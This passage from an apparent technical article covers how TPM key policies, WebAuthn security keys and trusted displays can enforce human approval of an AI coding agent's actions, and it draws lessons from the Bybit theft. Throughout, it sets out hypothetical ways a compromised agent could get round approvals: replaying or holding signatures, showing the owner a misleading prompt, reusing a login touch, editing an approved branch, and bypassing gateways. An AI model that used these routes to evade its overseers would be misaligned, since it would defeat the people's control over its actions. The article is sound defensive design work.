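| PolicyPCR, value 11 | 00111² mod 97 | 02 |
| PolicySigned, A's key | 02224² mod 97 | 49 |
| PolicySigned, B's key | 49261² mod 97 | 31 |

The owner therefore creates the write key with the digest 31. Other attempts end elsewhere:

| Attempt | Digests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Skip A | 00, 02, 27 | 27, refused |
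| Stop after A | 00, 02, 49 | 49, refused |
| Present B before A | 00, 02, 27, 22 | 22, refused |
| Edit the agent's policy, then obtain both approvals | 00, 86, 81, 43 | 43, refused |

In the last attempt, the PCR holds 35. If the software gives 11 as the expected value, the command returns an error. If it gives no expected value, the TPM uses 35, and the digest is wrong from that step on. A forgery of A's signature also causes an error and leaves the digest at 02. As with a PCR, a real hash makes it infeasible to find another input that leads to 31.

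The real PolicySigned also adds an optional label to the digest. It hashes in the name and the label in two separate steps, so that a name of 123 with a label of 456 cannot give the same result as a name of 12 with a label of 3456.

The Trusted Computing Group points out that checking the software first makes the session fail before anybody has to respond to a prompt if the machine is in the wrong state.

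An administrator cannot read a key's conditions from the stored digest, and a mistake in the order of the steps can produce a key that nobody can use. *Making TPM Extended Authorization Practical* (Ghozal and Gunn, 2025) presents a tool for building and debugging key policies. The tool outputs the digest, a script that repeats the steps on a TPM, and a log that traces the calculation.

### What an approver signs

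The digest records whose approval the software presented, but not what the approval covered. That depends on four fields, which the approver's device hashes and signs:

aHash = H(nonceTPM || expiration || cpHashA || policyRef)

- `nonceTPM` is the session's nonce, at least 16 bytes long. Including it makes the approval valid in this session only.
- `expiration` is a time limit in seconds. If the approval includes the nonce, the limit runs from the start of the session.
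- `cpHashA` is the hash of the command that the approver is authorising, with its parameters. In the example, this is the command to sign one particular grant.
- `policyRef` is the optional label. A fingerprint reader that signs for several people can use it to indicate whose finger it recognised. Because the label enters the digest, the key can require one particular person.

All four are optional. If an approver sets no restrictions, the signature covers only the hash of four zero bytes, which represent an expiration of zero. The example in *tpm2_policysigned(1)*, a manual page for the widely used TPM programs in tpm2-tools, creates such a signature, which never expires and is valid for any command in any session. An agent with one from A and one from B could use the write key to sign anything whenever the machine's software state was right.

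The owner can't use the key policy to block unrestricted approvals. PolicySigned adds only the approver's key name and the label to the digest, so a session with an unrestricted approval also ends at 31. The approvers' devices must therefore include the nonce and the command hash in every approval. When both approvals contain a command hash, the TPM checks that the hashes match, so A and B cannot approve different grants in one session.

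If the expiration is negative, the TPM returns a ticket that software can present in later sessions instead of the signature until the time runs out. The agent cannot make the expiration negative itself, because the approver's signature covers that value, but an approver's device should refuse to sign a negative expiration when the approval is for a single use.

### Alternatives, switches and updates

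The owner may want an emergency route that lets a third person, C, approve alone after the software check. If the name of C's key is 48, this route ends with the digest 02248² mod 97 = 95. *PolicyOR* can then join the two routes. The software gives the TPM a list of acceptable digests, here 31 and 95. If the session's digest is on the list, the TPM replaces it with a hash of zeros, the command code and the list. With 3 as the command code, the result is 0033195² mod 97 = 53, whichever route the software took.

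The owner would create the write key with 53 instead of 31. The agent cannot add a digest to the list, since that would change the result, and even reversing the two entries gives 85. A list can hold eight digests, but one PolicyOR can include the result of another, so two levels allow 64 routes. The owner could require a quorum by giving each acceptable combination of approvers its own route. But the key is only as safe as its easiest route, and misusing C's emergency route takes one dishonest or careless person instead of two.

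*PolicyNV* compares a value in the TPM's permanent storage with a value that the software supplies. The owner could use it as a switch by storing 1 when agents may receive write access and 0 when they may not. Anyone who can change the stored value controls the switch, so the agent must not be able to change it. The TPM checks the value when the software runs PolicyNV but not again when the software uses the key, so changing the value to 0 does not stop a session that has already passed the check. Running PolicyNV after B's approval keeps the time between the check and the key's use short.

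When the owner installs a new version of the enforcer, the PCR changes and no session can reach 31 any more, a problem the Trusted Computing Group calls brittleness. *PolicyAuthorize* addresses this by letting a designated authority sign the digests it accepts. The TPM first verifies the authority's signature and issues a ticket as proof, which PolicyAuthorize then checks, according to Arch Linux's *tpm2_policyauthorize(1)*. If the authority has signed the session's current digest, the TPM resets that digest to zeros and extends it with the name of the authority's key, so every accepted software version leads to the same digest.

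For the write key, the series would be PolicyPCR, PolicyAuthorize with the owner's key, and then PolicySigned for A and B. PolicyAuthorize clears the digest built by the commands before it, so if it came last, the holder of the owner's key could accept a digest that involved no approvals. Placing it before the PolicySigned commands lets that holder change only the software condition. The owner has to keep this key off the agent's machine, or the agent could use it to accept an enforcer it had modified.

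A signature on an old version remains valid after an update, so the machine could be rolled back to an enforcer with a known bug. A variant called PolicyAuthorizeNV accepts only the digest currently stored in the TPM's non-volatile memory.

### The order of proofs and the order of approvals

The digest 31 shows only that the software presented A's approval before B's, not that A approved first. Both approvals cover the same nonce and the same command hash, so the software can send the request to both people at once. If B signs at 10:00 and A signs at 10:05, the software can hold B's signature for five minutes and then present the two in the required order, and the TPM cannot detect this.

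The order of signing matters when B is supposed to review A's decision. For example, A may be the developer who knows the code, and B a security reviewer who should sign only after A has examined the request. Enforcing this order requires B to sign something that doesn't exist until A has signed.

The data that the write key is about to sign can include a signature by A, and the command hash covers that data. A's signature does not fit directly into any of the four fields, because the nonce has to match the session, the command hash has to match the one A approved, and the expiration is only a number. The label enters the digest, so the owner would have to know it when creating the key. The specification does not describe the following protocol, but the fields it defines are enough to build it.

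1. The software opens a session, obtains the fresh nonce N, and runs PolicyPCR.
2. A's device signs the grant together with N, which gives the signature s.
3. A's device calculates d, the hash of the grant, N and s. This is what the write key will sign. The device then signs an approval for the TPM that covers N and the command to sign d.
4. B's device verifies s, calculates d for itself, and signs its own approval for N and the same command.
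5. The software presents A's approval and then B's. The session reaches 31, and the write key signs d.
6. The repository's server receives the grant, N, s and the write key's signature. It checks that A signed the grant with N, and that the write key signed the hash of all three.

In symbols:

```
s          = Sign_A(grant || N)
d          = H(grant || N || s)
approval_B = Sign_B(H(N || expiration || cpHash(sign d) || label))
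```

B must have signed after A, because B's approval covers d, and nobody can calculate d before A's device has produced s. A must have signed after the session began, because A's signature covers N. If the software had collected B's approval before A signed, that approval would cover a different value, and the TPM would reject it if it were submitted with A's.

The server's check protects against devices that sign any hash they receive. The TPM cannot check whether d contains a real signature, so software could put a random number in place of s, get B's approval before A's, and still reach 31. The server would then find that s is not A's signature and refuse the grant.

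The protocol requires the session to stay open until both people have responded. If a restart resets the TPM, the session ends and A and B have to sign again. The protocol enforces only the order of the signatures, so B could still have decided the day before to approve whatever A approved.

### Which adversaries this stops

A software-only adversary may be able to send commands to the TPM, but it cannot produce the approvals, so its sessions never reach 31.

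An adversary that controls the host can open sessions, withhold signatures, and replace commands on their way to the TPM. PolicyPCR stops it only if its interference changes the measurements. An agent that exploits an operating system bug after startup does not change the PCRs. The approvals then have to stop it, which they can do only if A's and B's private keys are in separate devices. If B's key were in the same TPM without conditions of its own, the agent could request B's signature too.

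The command hash is just as important against this adversary. Without it, the agent could wait for both approvals and then have the write key sign a different grant. The hash restricts the TPM to signing the grant that A and B approved, but the agent can still show them a false description of that grant before they sign.

An attacker with physical access who extracts the write key from the chip can use it without meeting the key policy's conditions, because only the TPM enforces them. An attacker who can only feed the TPM false measurements can satisfy PolicyPCR but still needs both approvals. The chained protocol helps even when the write key is stolen, because the server also requires A's signature on the grant. If each grant contains a fresh nonce from the server, the thief cannot reuse an old signature from A.

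## How a device proves that a person approved an action

For the conditions on the write key to stop the agent, A's and B's devices must sign only when A and B agree. The agent may control one of the computers that pass requests to those devices, so each device needs its own way to detect that a person responded, and its signature has to show what the person responded to.

### A button wired to the chip

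An agent that controls the operating system can forge a click on "Approve" in a dialog box. Adding a security chip doesn't prevent this if the chip signs whenever the operating system reports a click. The agent can also forge a key press, because the operating system reports those too. Preventing forgery requires a button whose signal reaches the chip without passing through software that the agent could control.

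Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes such a path, a physical link from a button to the Secure Enclave, which is a protected processor separate from the main one. The link bypasses the operating system, and Apple designed it so that even software running in the kernel cannot fake a press. Every iPhone since the iPhone X has this link, as does every Mac with Apple's own processors. To confirm an Apple Pay payment with Face ID, the user double-presses the side button. On devices with Touch ID, the fingerprint scan itself confirms the payment.

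Face ID needs the extra button press because a camera can recognise people who are not trying to approve anything. Daring Fireball's *'Secure Intent' on Apple Devices* (2021) points out that an on-screen confirmation would be only as secure as the operating system, so malware could in theory fake it.

The button's wiring prevents the agent from faking a press, but it does not protect the on-screen prompt that tells the user to press it, because the operating system draws that prompt. If the owner's laptop used such a button for approvals, the agent could ask the chip to approve write access while showing the owner a request to confirm a small payment. The owner would then approve write access by pressing the button. Preventing this requires a trusted display, or at least a separate device for approvals.

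A security key applies the same principle outside the computer. The YubiKey, made by Yubico, plugs into a USB port and has its own touch sensor. When the computer requests a signature, the key produces it only after someone touches the sensor. The YubiKey has no screen, so it has the same weakness as Apple's button.

### What a login signature covers

Security keys mostly sign logins, using WebAuthn, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). A companion standard, the Client to Authenticator Protocol (CTAP), defines how the computer and an external key exchange messages. W3C made WebAuthn Level 3 a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard, on 25 August 2026. It published the first public draft of Level 4, *Web Authentication* (2026), on 15 September.

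W3C calls the device an authenticator. When a user registers with a website, the authenticator creates a key pair for that site and gives the site the public key. At each login, the site sends a challenge and the authenticator returns a signed response, called an assertion. The signature covers one block of data from the browser and one from the authenticator.

| Block | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
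| Client data, from the browser | Type | Marks the response as a login, not a registration |
| | Challenge | The value the website sent |
| | Origin | The address of the page that asked |
| Authenticator data | Domain hash, 32 bytes | The domain the key pair belongs to |
| | Flags, 1 byte | User presence, user verification and other facts |
| | Counter, 4 bytes | A number that normally rises with every assertion |

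In symbols:

signature = Sign(authenticator data || H(client data))

The browser hashes the challenge and the origin and sends the authenticator only the hash, so the authenticator signs both without receiving either in readable form.

The challenge works as a nonce, so the website rejects an old assertion.

Checking the origin protects against misleading pages, provided the browser reports the origin correctly. Suppose the policy enforcer runs at approve.example.com, its key pairs belong to example.com, and the coding agent can publish test pages at preview.example.com. WebAuthn allows a page on a subdomain to use the parent domain's key pairs. The agent could request write access, copy the enforcer's challenge into a test page, and invite the owner to touch the YubiKey to view the page. The domain hash would be correct, but the browser would record preview.example.com as the origin, and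 an enforcer that accepts only its own address would refuse the assertion.

The counter helps expose copied authenticators. If a new value is not higher than the last one, two copies of the private key may be in use. A malfunction or responses arriving out of order can also cause this, and some authenticators leave the counter at zero, so W3C treats a mismatch as a warning rather than proof.

One flag shows whether the private key is eligible for backup. Many consumer passkeys, the login credentials that phones and browsers store, synchronise between a person's devices. If the owner's approval key synchronises to the laptop where the agent works, the agent may be able to use it. The enforcer can refuse credentials that have the backup flag set. It must also check what kind of authenticator it enrolled, because W3C allows an authenticator to be ordinary software, which can set the presence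 flag without a touch.

None of these fields describes an action. In W3C's sample code, the challenge is 32 random bytes. If the owner signs in at 9:00 and the agent asks for write access at 9:01, the assertion from 9:00 contains no evidence about the request. W3C writes that an assertion represents consent to "a specific transaction, such as logging in, or completing a purchase", but whoever chooses the challenge has to link it to the purchase.

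### Putting the action into the challenge

The website chooses the challenge, so the enforcer can use a 32-byte SHA-256 hash of the requested action as its challenge. WebAuthn does not prescribe this use, but browsers and security keys support it without changes.

The enforcer first writes the action in a fixed format, for example:

```
{
  "service": "repository-enforcer",
  "agent": "coding-agent-7",
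  "action": "grant-write",
  "branch": "fix-login",
  "access_ends": "2026-10-07T15:00:00Z"
}
```

It then generates a random nonce of fixed length and calculates the challenge:

challenge = H(action || nonce)

The browser places the challenge in the client data, and the YubiKey signs the hash of that data. When the assertion comes back, the enforcer recalculates the challenge from the nonce and the action it is about to carry out. Without the nonce, the same action would always produce the same challenge, and the agent could reuse an old approval.

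The toy hash from the earlier examples shows the effect, with 14 standing for write access to one branch, 15 for write access to every branch, and 73 for the nonce. For access to one branch, the owner's YubiKey signs the challenge 1473² mod 97 = 33.

| What the agent tries | Challenge the enforcer calculates | Challenge in the assertion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the approval as given | 1473² mod 97 = 33 | 33 | Allowed |
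| Change the request to every branch | 1573² mod 97 = 53 | 33 | Refused |
| Submit the old approval for a new request, with nonce 74 | 1474² mod 97 = 70 | 33 | Refused |

The enforcer could instead send a random challenge and record in a database which action it belongs to. This works equally well while the enforcer and its database are intact. But the link between signature and action exists only in the database, so anyone who can edit it can attach the owner's signature to a different action. If the challenge contains a hash of the action, an auditor who has the action, the nonce and the assertion can check the link independently.

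An agent that controls the host can still misuse the owner's genuine touch of a security key. The agent requests write access, receives the proper challenge, and waits until the owner signs in to a webmail account. It then sends the YubiKey the enforcer's domain and client data that the agent wrote itself, with approve.example.com as the origin. The owner touches the key to log in to webmail, and the enforcer receives a valid approval for write access. The signature proves which action the key signed for, but it doesn't prove that the owner meant to approve that action. Approving from a phone or computer that the agent cannot reach prevents this attack.

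### Signing the action itself

More directly, the security key can sign the action itself instead of a login message that contains the action's hash. YubiKeys with firmware 5.8 support this as a preview feature. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* explains that the previewSign extension signs exactly the bytes it receives, without adding authenticator data or client data. Each signature requires one touch of the key. The client normally hashes a long document first and sends the YubiKey the digest.

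For the write key in the TPM, PolicySigned accepts an approver's signature only over the hash of its four approval fields. The signature in an ordinary WebAuthn assertion always covers the authenticator data as well, so PolicySigned can never accept it. In principle, previewSign could produce the required signature, because it outputs a standard signature of a type that many TPMs can check.

However, the YubiKey would not check what it signs. If the agent controlled A's computer, it could submit the hash of an unrestricted approval, and A's touch would make that approval valid. To prevent this, software on a separate, trusted machine would have to build each approval and confirm that it contains the nonce and the command hash.

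Removing the WebAuthn data also removes its protections. The verifier receives the document, the signature and a public key. The signed bytes include no origin, presence flag or counter unless someone has put equivalent information in the document. The verifier therefore has to rely on enrolment to establish that the key belongs to a device that requires a touch.

The preview creates its keys through Asynchronous Remote Key Generation (ARKG). The YubiKey supplies a public seed once, and a server can then derive any number of public keys from it without contacting the device. For each signature, the server sends a ticket that the YubiKey uses to reconstruct the matching private key, which it discards after signing. Outsiders cannot tell that two keys come from the same YubiKey. This is good for privacy in a digital wallet, but an approval system usually needs to show who approved what, so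 its operator would have to record who each derived key belongs to.

Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* lists the signing extension alongside support for CTAP 2.3. Many of the other additions in CTAP 2.3 concern PIN rules and finding stored credentials, but one supports Secure Payment Confirmation, a W3C specification that lets a customer confirm a payment on a merchant's site with a credential from the bank. Gervais's *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask* explains that the browser presents the payment details and the bank checks that the signed details match the transaction it expects. This binds the signature to an action, but it works only for payments and is only as trustworthy as the browser that shows the details.

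| Component | Use in approvals | Status |
|---|---|---|
| WebAuthn Level 3 | Assertions that can carry an action's hash as the challenge | W3C Recommendation |
| CTAP 2.3 | Support for payment credentials, among other features | Published standard, included in YubiKey 5.8 |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | Signatures over payment details | Draft at W3C |
| previewSign | Signatures over arbitrary data | Preview, which Yubico has proposed for WebAuthn Level 4 |

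Yubico released the firmware on 21 July 2026, according to a Tech Times article that the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind CTAP, republished. The firmware is finished, but Yubico warns developers not to use previewSign in production because the extension and its algorithm will change. YubiKeys sold under the US government's FIPS certification remain on version 5.7.4. For production signing, Yubico's *YubiKey 5.8 Early Access* recommends PIV, an established smart-card standard that YubiKeys also support.

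### From an agent's request to its execution

IBM, Yubico and the identity company Auth0 have combined these components into an approval process for business agents. IBM outlines a process that runs roughly as follows.

1. An agent on IBM's watsonx.ai platform proposes an action.
2. A consent engine compares the action with a policy. It lets routine actions proceed and pauses those that need approval.
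3. Auth0 sends a request to the approver through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard for asking a person to authenticate on a separate device.
4. The approver reads the details, such as a transfer of $500,000 to a named vendor, and accepts or rejects them.
5. For the riskiest actions, the approver also touches a YubiKey, which produces a signature.
6. A service verifies the response, and the action goes ahead.

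Yubico's account of the process, co-written by IBM's Naveen Kaul, suggests requiring approval for payments above a threshold, access to highly sensitive documents, and code deployments to critical systems. In the running example, the consent engine would pause the request for write access, and Auth0 would contact the owner.

Sending the request to another device is better than showing a dialog on the agent's machine. An agent that controls that machine cannot change what the owner's phone displays unless it supplied the description. Gervais argues that the approval screen should take its details from the same structured description that the executing service will enforce.

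The companies do not specify which bytes the YubiKey signs or which service verifies the signature, and these details determine whom the owner has to trust. Under CIBA, the identity provider authenticates the person and then issues a token to the application that requested it. If Auth0 follows this pattern with an ordinary login challenge, the repository's server receives only Auth0's token. Auth0's records would then connect the touch to the write request, making Auth0 part of the trusted computing base. If the challenge were instead derived from a hash of the request, the repository's server could verify the owner's signature itself.

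If the consent engine classifies a request as routine, nobody receives a prompt and the YubiKey is not used. The agent must therefore be unable to edit the engine's policy or choose its own risk category.

### What agents receive in return

An approval system also has to decide what to give the agent once somebody has agreed. Two products designed for agents do this differently.

In March 2026, Yubico and Delinea, a company that manages privileged accounts, announced an integration built on Yubico's Role Delegation Token (Yubico, 2026). The token records that a particular person approved a particular action within a defined scope and constraints. The approver must sign the token's "envelope" with a YubiKey before the workflow can continue. SecurityBrief's *Yubico & Delinea link AI actions to human approval* (2026) gives production deployments and privileged configuration changes as examples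 of actions that would need this signature. Delinea's software then enforces the decision. Yubico's Albert Biketi described hardware attestation without such enforcement as "a signature with no enforcement point". The companies planned to offer early access from the second quarter of 2026.

HYPR, an identity company, sells a gateway called AgentPass. According to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*, an agent starts without permissions and can use only tools that its human supervisor's role allows. The supervisor authorises sensitive operations with a passkey. Intellyx's analyst note *HYPR* compares this arrangement to a work permit that might let an agent draft an email but not send it.

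The same Biometric Update article covers x401, a protocol from the company Proof whose signature explicitly includes the terms of the action.

| Product | What the person's key signs | Who verifies it | What the agent holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role Delegation Token | An envelope with the action's scope and constraints | Not specified; Delinea's platform enforces the decision | An identity linked to a human sponsor |
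| HYPR AgentPass | A passkey response, with no stated link to the action's details | Presumably HYPR's platform | Short-lived tokens, each for one tool |
| Proof x401 | Evidence linking a verified identity to the approved terms | The service that receives the request | Evidence to present to that service |

AgentPass explains most clearly what a compromised agent could steal. Its gateway keeps the real tool credentials, so the agent loses access when its short-lived token expires. In the running example, the coding agent would never hold the repository password.

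This protection works only for traffic that passes through the gateway. Biometric Update reports that HYPR can route and block coding agents' traffic on macOS, while its Windows 11 version mainly reports what they do. An agent on Windows could therefore use a stray repository credential to bypass the gateway. The Role Delegation Token has the same limitation, because a signed envelope has no effect on a server that does not require one.

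### Four claims behind one touch

Sellers of these products often claim that a touch proves much more than it does. The Tech Times article says that touching a YubiKey to approve a database change proves that "a human consciously authorized that specific action". TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, written by a Yubico product manager, calls the result proof of human intent. These descriptions combine four claims that each need separate evidence.

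| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone touched the device | The presence flag | Somebody other than the owner touched it |
| It was the enrolled user | The verification flag | Another person knows the PIN or has enrolled a fingerprint |
| A living person was there | A liveness test during a biometric scan | The person may have been doing something else |
| That person agreed to this action | A signature over the action and a trustworthy display of it | The person may not have understood the action |

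WebAuthn Level 3 distinguishes user presence from user verification. The enforcer must require user verification in its request and then check the flag in the response, because an assertion without verification still succeeds if the request only marks verification as preferred.

User verification does not identify a named person either. W3C notes that repeated verification with a credential indicates the same user each time, but that several people who share a device may count as one user. To tie an approval to a specific verified identity, somebody has to establish whose key it is, the key has to verify its user, and the owner has to be the only person who knows the PIN. Kaul claims that a YubiKey tap ties an approval to such an identity, but the tap alone does not meet these conditions. Typing the PIN on the agent's machine puts the last condition in doubt, because an agent that controls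 the machine can record the PIN and then needs only a touch from somebody to get an approval.

A liveness test checks for evidence that a biometric sample came from a living subject at the time of capture, rather than from a photograph or a replayed recording. Neither WebAuthn flag provides this evidence. As Gervais points out, a successful user verification does not reveal which method the device used, so an assertion made after a face scan may look the same as one made after a PIN.

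A fresh scan of the right person does not show that they agreed to an action. Gervais cites SP 800-63B-4, the authentication guideline in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recognises that people can present a biometric without intending to authenticate. A front-facing camera can capture a face during ordinary use, so NIST requires an explicit act in that case, such as tapping a button. Apple's double-press meets the same need with a button that software cannot imitate, but a person who intends to authenticate may not intend to grant write access.

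Under the guideline, NIST also no longer accepts phone prompts that ask users to compare two codes and then approve, because users may approve without comparing. Attackers exploit this by sending repeated requests. Approving with a YubiKey takes slightly more effort, but an owner who is used to touching it for every prompt can approve without reading.

The fourth claim therefore depends on the signature being bound to the action and on the owner having seen an accurate display of that action. W3C defines consent as including reading and understanding the prompt, and no flag can show that the owner did so. An enforcer's log should record what the hardware established, such as "key 17 signed this action after user verification", and leave out claims about what the owner understood.

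### Expiry, reuse and changes after approval

A valid signature does not by itself limit how often or for how long the agent may use it. The approval record from the UT Austin lecture addressed this with a hash, an expiry time and a nonce. With a security key, the enforcer makes the following checks.

1. Recalculate the challenge from the action about to run and the stored nonce, and compare it with the client data.
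2. Confirm that the time limit has not passed.
3. Compare the origin and the domain hash with the expected values.
4. Check the presence flag and, where the policy demands it, the verification flag.
5. Verify the signature with the approver's enrolled public key, and check the counter.
6. Confirm that the nonce is unused and mark it as used in a single step.
7. Carry out the action.

The sixth step has to look up the nonce and mark it in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, the agent can submit the same approval twice at once, and both copies may pass. The enforcer marks the nonce before acting because the opposite order could let the agent repeat the action after a crash. If the enforcer fails between the last two steps, the owner has to approve again.

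The enforcer has to measure the time limit with its own clock, because a WebAuthn assertion contains no timestamp. A WebAuthn request has a timeout, five minutes in W3C's sample code, but it only limits how long the browser waits for the user. An agent that controls the browser could hold a signed assertion for a week before submitting it. The enforcer should record when it issued the nonce and discard the nonce when the limit passes.

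Approvals also need to be specific to a service. If a test server and the production server share a domain and both accept the owner's key, the agent might try to use an approval for one server on the other. Each server should issue its own nonces and include its name in the action.

In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves an agent's purchase of machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. Tsipursky argues that a material change should invalidate the approval and trigger a new decision. European Union law already works this way for remote electronic payments. Gervais explains that the authentication code must be specific to the amount and the payee, and that changing either invalidates the code.

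A hash is stricter than Tsipursky's rule because it changes with any edit, even an immaterial one. A purchase could fail because of an extra full stop in the supplier's name. The usual remedy is to hash only the fields that matter, in a fixed format, and to state any permitted variation in the action itself. For example, an owner who sees and approves "up to 10 units" has also approved an order for 8.

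The agent can also change something that the approved action refers to, without changing the action itself. Suppose the owner approves merging the branch `fix-login` into the main code, and the agent then adds another commit to that branch. The action is still "merge fix-login", so the hash matches and the enforcer merges code that the owner never saw. The action should instead name the commit by its identifier, which Git (the version control system) calculates by hashing the commit's content and history. Any later commit has a different identifier and needs a new approval.

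A grant of write access until 15:00 is broader still, because the owner approves once and the agent can then write anything to the branch until the grant expires. No nonce or hash limits the changes, because the owner approved only the access. Gervais recommends reserving fresh confirmation for consequential actions, including any that widen the agent's own permissions, and letting other work proceed under an existing mandate. For the coding agent, a short grant on a separate branch could cover routine work, with a new touch for each merge into the main code. The log should record a write at 14:30 as an action under the earlier grant, not as one the owner approved at 14:30.

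## What the approver is shown and how much a person can judge

A valid signature from a genuine device can cover an action that the approver never saw. The owner's YubiKey has no screen, so an agent that controls the computer or phone showing the request can show the owner one action and have the key sign another.

To close this gap, the approver needs an accurate description of the action and enough time and attention to judge it. Hardware can help a great deal with the description but much less with the judgement.

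### How a trusted display works

The best-known trusted displays are on hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to someone's cryptocurrency. A laptop prepares a payment and sends it to the wallet. The wallet shows the destination, amount and fee on its own screen, and signs the payment once the user confirms.

Foundation, a company that makes these wallets, proposes the same arrangement for AI agents in its 2026 essay *The Missing AI Layer Is Not Security. It's Authority*. The company argues that security keys are excellent for logging in but do not show what an action means, and that HSMs sign automatically, far from the person making the decision. Foundation is promoting its own product, but the YubiKey example shows that the gap is real.

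For the coding agent's request, such a device could work like this:

1. The policy enforcer sends the device the action in a fixed format, with a nonce.
2. The device parses the action itself and refuses it if a field is missing or unknown.
3. It displays the fields that matter: coding-agent-7, write access, branch `fix-login`, until 15:00 UTC.
4. The owner presses a button on the device.
5. The device signs a hash of the nonce and the same bytes that it parsed.

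The agent's machine can carry these messages, but it cannot change what the owner reads without also changing what the device signs. If the device accepted a readable description and a separate hash, the agent could pair a harmless description with the hash of a different action.

The device and the enforcer must also interpret the bytes the same way. Suppose the agent's request contains the field `branch` twice, first as `fix-login` and then as `main`, and the enforcer forwards it unchanged. Some programs use the first value and others the last. The device could display `fix-login` while the enforcer grants access to `main`, so both should reject duplicate fields.

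### Android Protected Confirmation

Google built a trusted display into Android 9, and its Pixel 3 phones were the first to support it (9to5Google, *Google Pixel 3 and Pixel 3 XL are the first to support Android Protected Confirmation*). The feature does not need a separate device. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation*, the program that shows the prompt and the service that controls the signing key both run in the phone's trusted execution environment, so the prompt should remain trustworthy even if an attacker has taken over Android's kernel.

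Google's *Android Protected Confirmation* describes the process for app developers. An app supplies a short text and some extra data, which should include a nonce. The phone displays the text, and if the user accepts it, the app can use a special key to sign the text and extra data together. The server then checks the signature, the nonce, and a certificate showing that the key requires this kind of confirmation.

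Google warns that the user has confirmed only the text, not the extra data signed with it. Suppose an app puts "write access to fix-login" in the text and "write access to every branch" in the extra data. A server that acts on the extra data would grant access that the user never read about. Google's *ConfirmationPrompt* recommends that the server generate the expected text itself and compare it with the signed text.

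The requirements for phone makers, set out in Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation implementation*, cover several ways in which a hostile operating system could interfere:

- No component under the kernel's control may be able to send a signal along the wire to a physical confirmation button.
- The prompt must ignore input for at least one second, so that a user has time to react to an unexpected prompt.
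- Nothing may appear on top of the prompt, and screen-sharing software may not display it.
- The prompt does not rotate, because a compromised system could use rotation to place the buttons misleadingly.
- The message may take up at most 6,144 bytes. If the text does not fit on the screen in full, the phone must cancel the transaction.

It is unclear whether Google still supports the feature. The Android Open Source Project's *Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation*, a note attached to a change in Android's code, announces that the project is retiring it. Each phone maker had to write and maintain its own display code for the TEE, which was expensive, and few app developers used the feature. But the more common alternatives are less secure, according to the note.

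A change recorded in OmniROM, a variant of Android, removed deprecation warnings from Android Protected Confirmation and described them as an "inadvertent partial deprecation" (*Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*). Google's reference page, last updated in February 2026, has no such warning, but it says that the feature needs dedicated hardware and may not be available. An owner who wants to use it for approvals should therefore test it on the particular phone. The prompt may not work while accessibility services are running, so approvers who rely on them may need another method.

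### Actions that do not fit on the screen

The request for write access to one branch takes about 160 characters in the format used earlier, so it fits on a phone. A 500-line code change, at 40 characters per line, takes 20,000 characters, more than three times Android's limit, and a hardware wallet's screen is smaller than a phone's. Even if a device could scroll through the change, the owner could not review code properly a few lines at a time.

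The device could instead show the commit's identifier, but a person cannot tell what the code does from this string of 40 or more letters and digits. The owner would need to read the change on another computer that the agent cannot access. That computer would fetch the commit and calculate its identifier, which the owner could then compare with the one on the approval device.

This works, but it adds the second computer to the trusted computing base. It also relies on the owner to compare two long strings every time, which people are likely to skip when they are busy.

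### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that used hardware devices to approve transactions. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required signatures from at least three people.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how the attackers deceived Bybit's signers. Bybit prepared its transactions and collected signatures through a website run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. The attackers compromised a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the site's code. The site still worked normally for other customers. When Bybit's signers opened what looked like a routine transfer, the site displayed that transfer but sent different data to their devices. After obtaining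 a signature, it restored the original data, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.

The attackers obtained three valid signatures in this way, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. They did not need to break a device or steal a key. The signatures authorised replacing the program that controlled the wallet with the attackers' own, which let them empty the wallet. In the running example, an attacker would ask the owner to approve one write to the repository, then use the signature to replace the policy enforcer.

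The signers could have looked at their devices. CertiK reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said he had not checked the transaction data on his Ledger, a brand of hardware wallet. An investigator quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reached a similar conclusion about the signers as a group. But checking would not have been easy. According to American Banker, Zhou complained that signing such a transfer "doesn't exactly show the destination; it shows a lot of code".

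To find out what a careful signer might have seen, Rivas and colleagues displayed the genuine and altered requests on a different hardware wallet, a Trezor Model T. The two looked slightly different, but a person could not read either. The most important difference was a field changed from 0 to 1, which meant Bybit's wallet would run another program's code as if it were its own. Even a signer who knew this might have approved the request, because Bybit had legitimately signed a similar transaction the month before. CertiK adds that the altered request appeared to call an ordinary "transfer" function.

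### What a clear display would have changed

A device that showed the transaction's fields would have given each signer a view that the altered website could not falsify. Rivas and colleagues believe that such a display can help even when an attacker fully controls the signer's laptop. But the signers would still have had to look at the display and understand it. EIP-712, the standard that wallets use to display structured messages, does not make instructions nested inside other instructions readable, and the dangerous part of the Bybit transaction was nested.

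If the device had decoded that part and displayed "replace the program that controls this wallet", a signer who expected a transfer would probably have stopped. But the device would have needed to know how to interpret every kind of instruction the wallet accepts, and Bybit's wallet could run arbitrary code.

Rivas and colleagues therefore suggest a simpler wallet that can make only the transfers Bybit needed. A request would then contain just a few readable fields and could not replace the wallet's program. They also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed rules, which would work even if the signers were not paying attention. By the same reasoning, the coding agent's format for requesting write access should not be able to express a change to the policy.

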